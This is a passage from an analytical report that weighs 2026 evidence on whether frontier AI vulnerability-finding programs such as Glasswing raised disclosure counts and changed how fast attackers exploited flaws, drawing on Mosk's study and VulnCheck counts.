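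*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, uses this exclusion to estimate the effect of access to the model. Disclosures were rising everywhere, so comparing the partners' counts before and after April would not isolate that effect. Mosk instead compares growth in disclosures at 13 firms (the launch partners and IBM) with growth at 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The difference between the two groups is the effect of access if both would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

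Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%. Before the launch, each Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the firms were not padding the total with trivial bugs. They also do not seem to have been clearing a backlog of old reports, which would have lengthened the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing it. That time fell from 75 days to 22.

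Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, disclose under the 2021 regulation, and have good AI models of their own. Mosk therefore also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, but only until May, because some of them may have gained access in June. That comparison gives a less certain rise of only about 40%. It is lower than the 120% from the Chinese comparison mostly because it stops in May. Measured against the Chinese firms, the rise was about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and it grew over the summer. The two comparisons roughly agree for the months they share, but only the Chinese one supports the claim that disclosures more than doubled.

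More reports could have overwhelmed the people who write fixes. Mosk checks this using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software companies. The Glasswing firms fixed these no more slowly than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to pass on fixes for flaws in those firms' software. These results cover only flaws that the companies have disclosed and do not show when users installed the fixes.

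Independent researchers search companies' software for flaws in return for rewards. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history. But they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' software, so some of the benefit probably spread to firms without access.

### Why so few CVEs in Anthropic's ledger

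In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of flaws that Claude had found. The company reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity, in VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, found that only 126 had become published CVEs and that attackers had exploited just one. The ledger had not grown since its launch, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline.

The 126 and the doubling can both be right because Garrity and Mosk counted different flaws. Garrity counted CVEs that could be traced to Anthropic's ledger, while Mosk counted everything that 13 firms disclosed, whoever found it. If Microsoft's staff use Mythos Preview to find a flaw in Windows and Microsoft publishes it, Mosk's count includes it but Garrity's may not. Before getting access to Mythos Preview, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, it published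 32. Across 13 firms, that is roughly 360 more a month, nearly three times Garrity's total. Garrity's count also stops in the summer, while disclosures kept rising until at least September.

Both counts are far below the number of flaws that AI has found. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk estimates that access added about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. Some findings may be duplicates or mistakes, but the rest will lead to patches that owners have to install and attackers can study.

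### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Attackers learn about flaws from disclosures, so a doubling of disclosures might have led to more attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* examines both the share and the number of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited. The share fell, but how much it fell depends on the comparison.

| Share of Glasswing firms' flaws | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
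|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

Before the launch, the 13 Glasswing firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's flaws (1.7%) within three months of disclosure. That number stayed at about 6.5 after the launch. If disclosures rise by two thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.0%, although customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

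A lower share of zero-days is weak evidence that AI made anyone safer. A company that scans its own code mostly finds flaws that no attacker is using, while many zero-days are discovered because someone notices an attack. Adding hundreds of unexploited flaws to the total lowers the share of zero-days even if the number of zero-days stays the same. If Glasswing were leaving attackers fewer flaws to exploit, that number should eventually fall too. This could take time, because attackers had probably found most of the zero-days of mid-2026 before Glasswing launched.

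Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established". Only 13 firms had access, so the usual statistical tests may overstate the result's certainty. The Chinese comparison also uses only eight exploited flaws, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products arrives a median of 175 days after disclosure, so a three-month count misses most of it. The finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change is also imprecise. The data rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

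The study can't show whether the exploit window shrank, because only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws from the launch period were first exploited within 90 days after disclosure. That is too few to estimate the typical time from disclosure to exploitation.

### Flaws that AI discovered

Garrity instead tracks flaws that AI helped to find in any company's software. Garrity combined Anthropic's disclosures with a list from a Berkeley research group and identified 1,061 such flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs in the same half-year.

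The share of flaws exploited within three months of publication is a better comparison than that ratio, because many of the newly exploited flaws were years old. In Mosk's data, that share was about 1% for all flaws and 1.8% for the Glasswing firms' flaws before the launch. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-discovered flaws could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%, a range that includes both figures. The data therefore give no reason to treat a flaw as more or less urgent because AI found it.

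The 1.3% is also a poor measure of attackers' own use of AI. PaperCut's flaws, which an attacker used AI to exploit, would be among the 14 only if a defender had found them with AI. Flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret are not counted. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told SiliconANGLE that there are probably many more zero-days of this kind than Google can trace. That is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns undetected attacks.

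### Whether AI is already collapsing the window

Google's public statements describe a large change. When Google Threat Intelligence Group introduced its September study, it concluded that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery and exploitation. In an earlier post, the group expected AI to let attackers of every skill level write exploits and to significantly shorten the timeline of attacks. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, and the page also promotes the company's AI defence product.

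Garrity reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the summer, calling AI's abilities in this area "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and their impact "real but modest". The main evidence was that attackers exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days, about as many as in earlier years, although the volume of CVEs had grown by 45% from the previous half-year.

Part of the disagreement comes from the periods the data cover. Garrity's data end in June. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* points out that Glasswing started in April and that Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own bug-finding systems only in May, so none of them ran for the whole half-year. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July update, up from 206 in June, then a record. The PaperCut campaign and Google's report of an automatic patch-reading tool came after that. Mosk's data run to late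 October, but the three-month figures cover only flaws published by May or June.

The figure of 200 will also grow as late reports arrive, but it would have to grow by nearly half just to match the rise in CVEs. Even then, attackers would have had more flaws to choose from but would not have exploited each one any faster.

Attackers' limited capacity is a better explanation for the flat numbers. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, in line with disclosures, while the number attackers exploited stayed the same. A criminal group that already has more usable flaws than it can exploit gains little from another hundred, and will probably keep choosing the few that pay best.

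If that is right, AI that carries out attacks will change the number of attacks more than AI that finds flaws or writes exploits. PaperCut is the best evidence that attackers already use AI to carry out attacks. One attacker used agents to do the work that had limited earlier campaigns and broke into hundreds of organisations in two days, but did not fully take over most of them. The campaign was limited less by the work of breaking in and more by the work of using the access.

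The usual statistics, including Garrity's count and Mosk's, would not show a rise in victims per flaw or a shorter time from the first attack to the mass attack. The PaperCut flaws add two CVEs to a catalog whether the attackers reach 40 systems or 440. The second wave also did not affect the date of first exploitation, because other people had exploited the flaws before the advisory.

Evidence from the first half of 2026 suggests that AI had a small effect on how soon attackers exploited new flaws. The two sets of counts agree, but they come from overlapping catalogs, so they are not fully independent, and there are few cases from that period. The evidence since August, mainly PaperCut and the automatic tool, points towards a larger effect. Otto also reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year. None of this evidence includes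 a measured time from patch to attack for more than one campaign. A three-month count for flaws disclosed in October, when PHP2Shell became public, cannot be complete before the end of January 2027.
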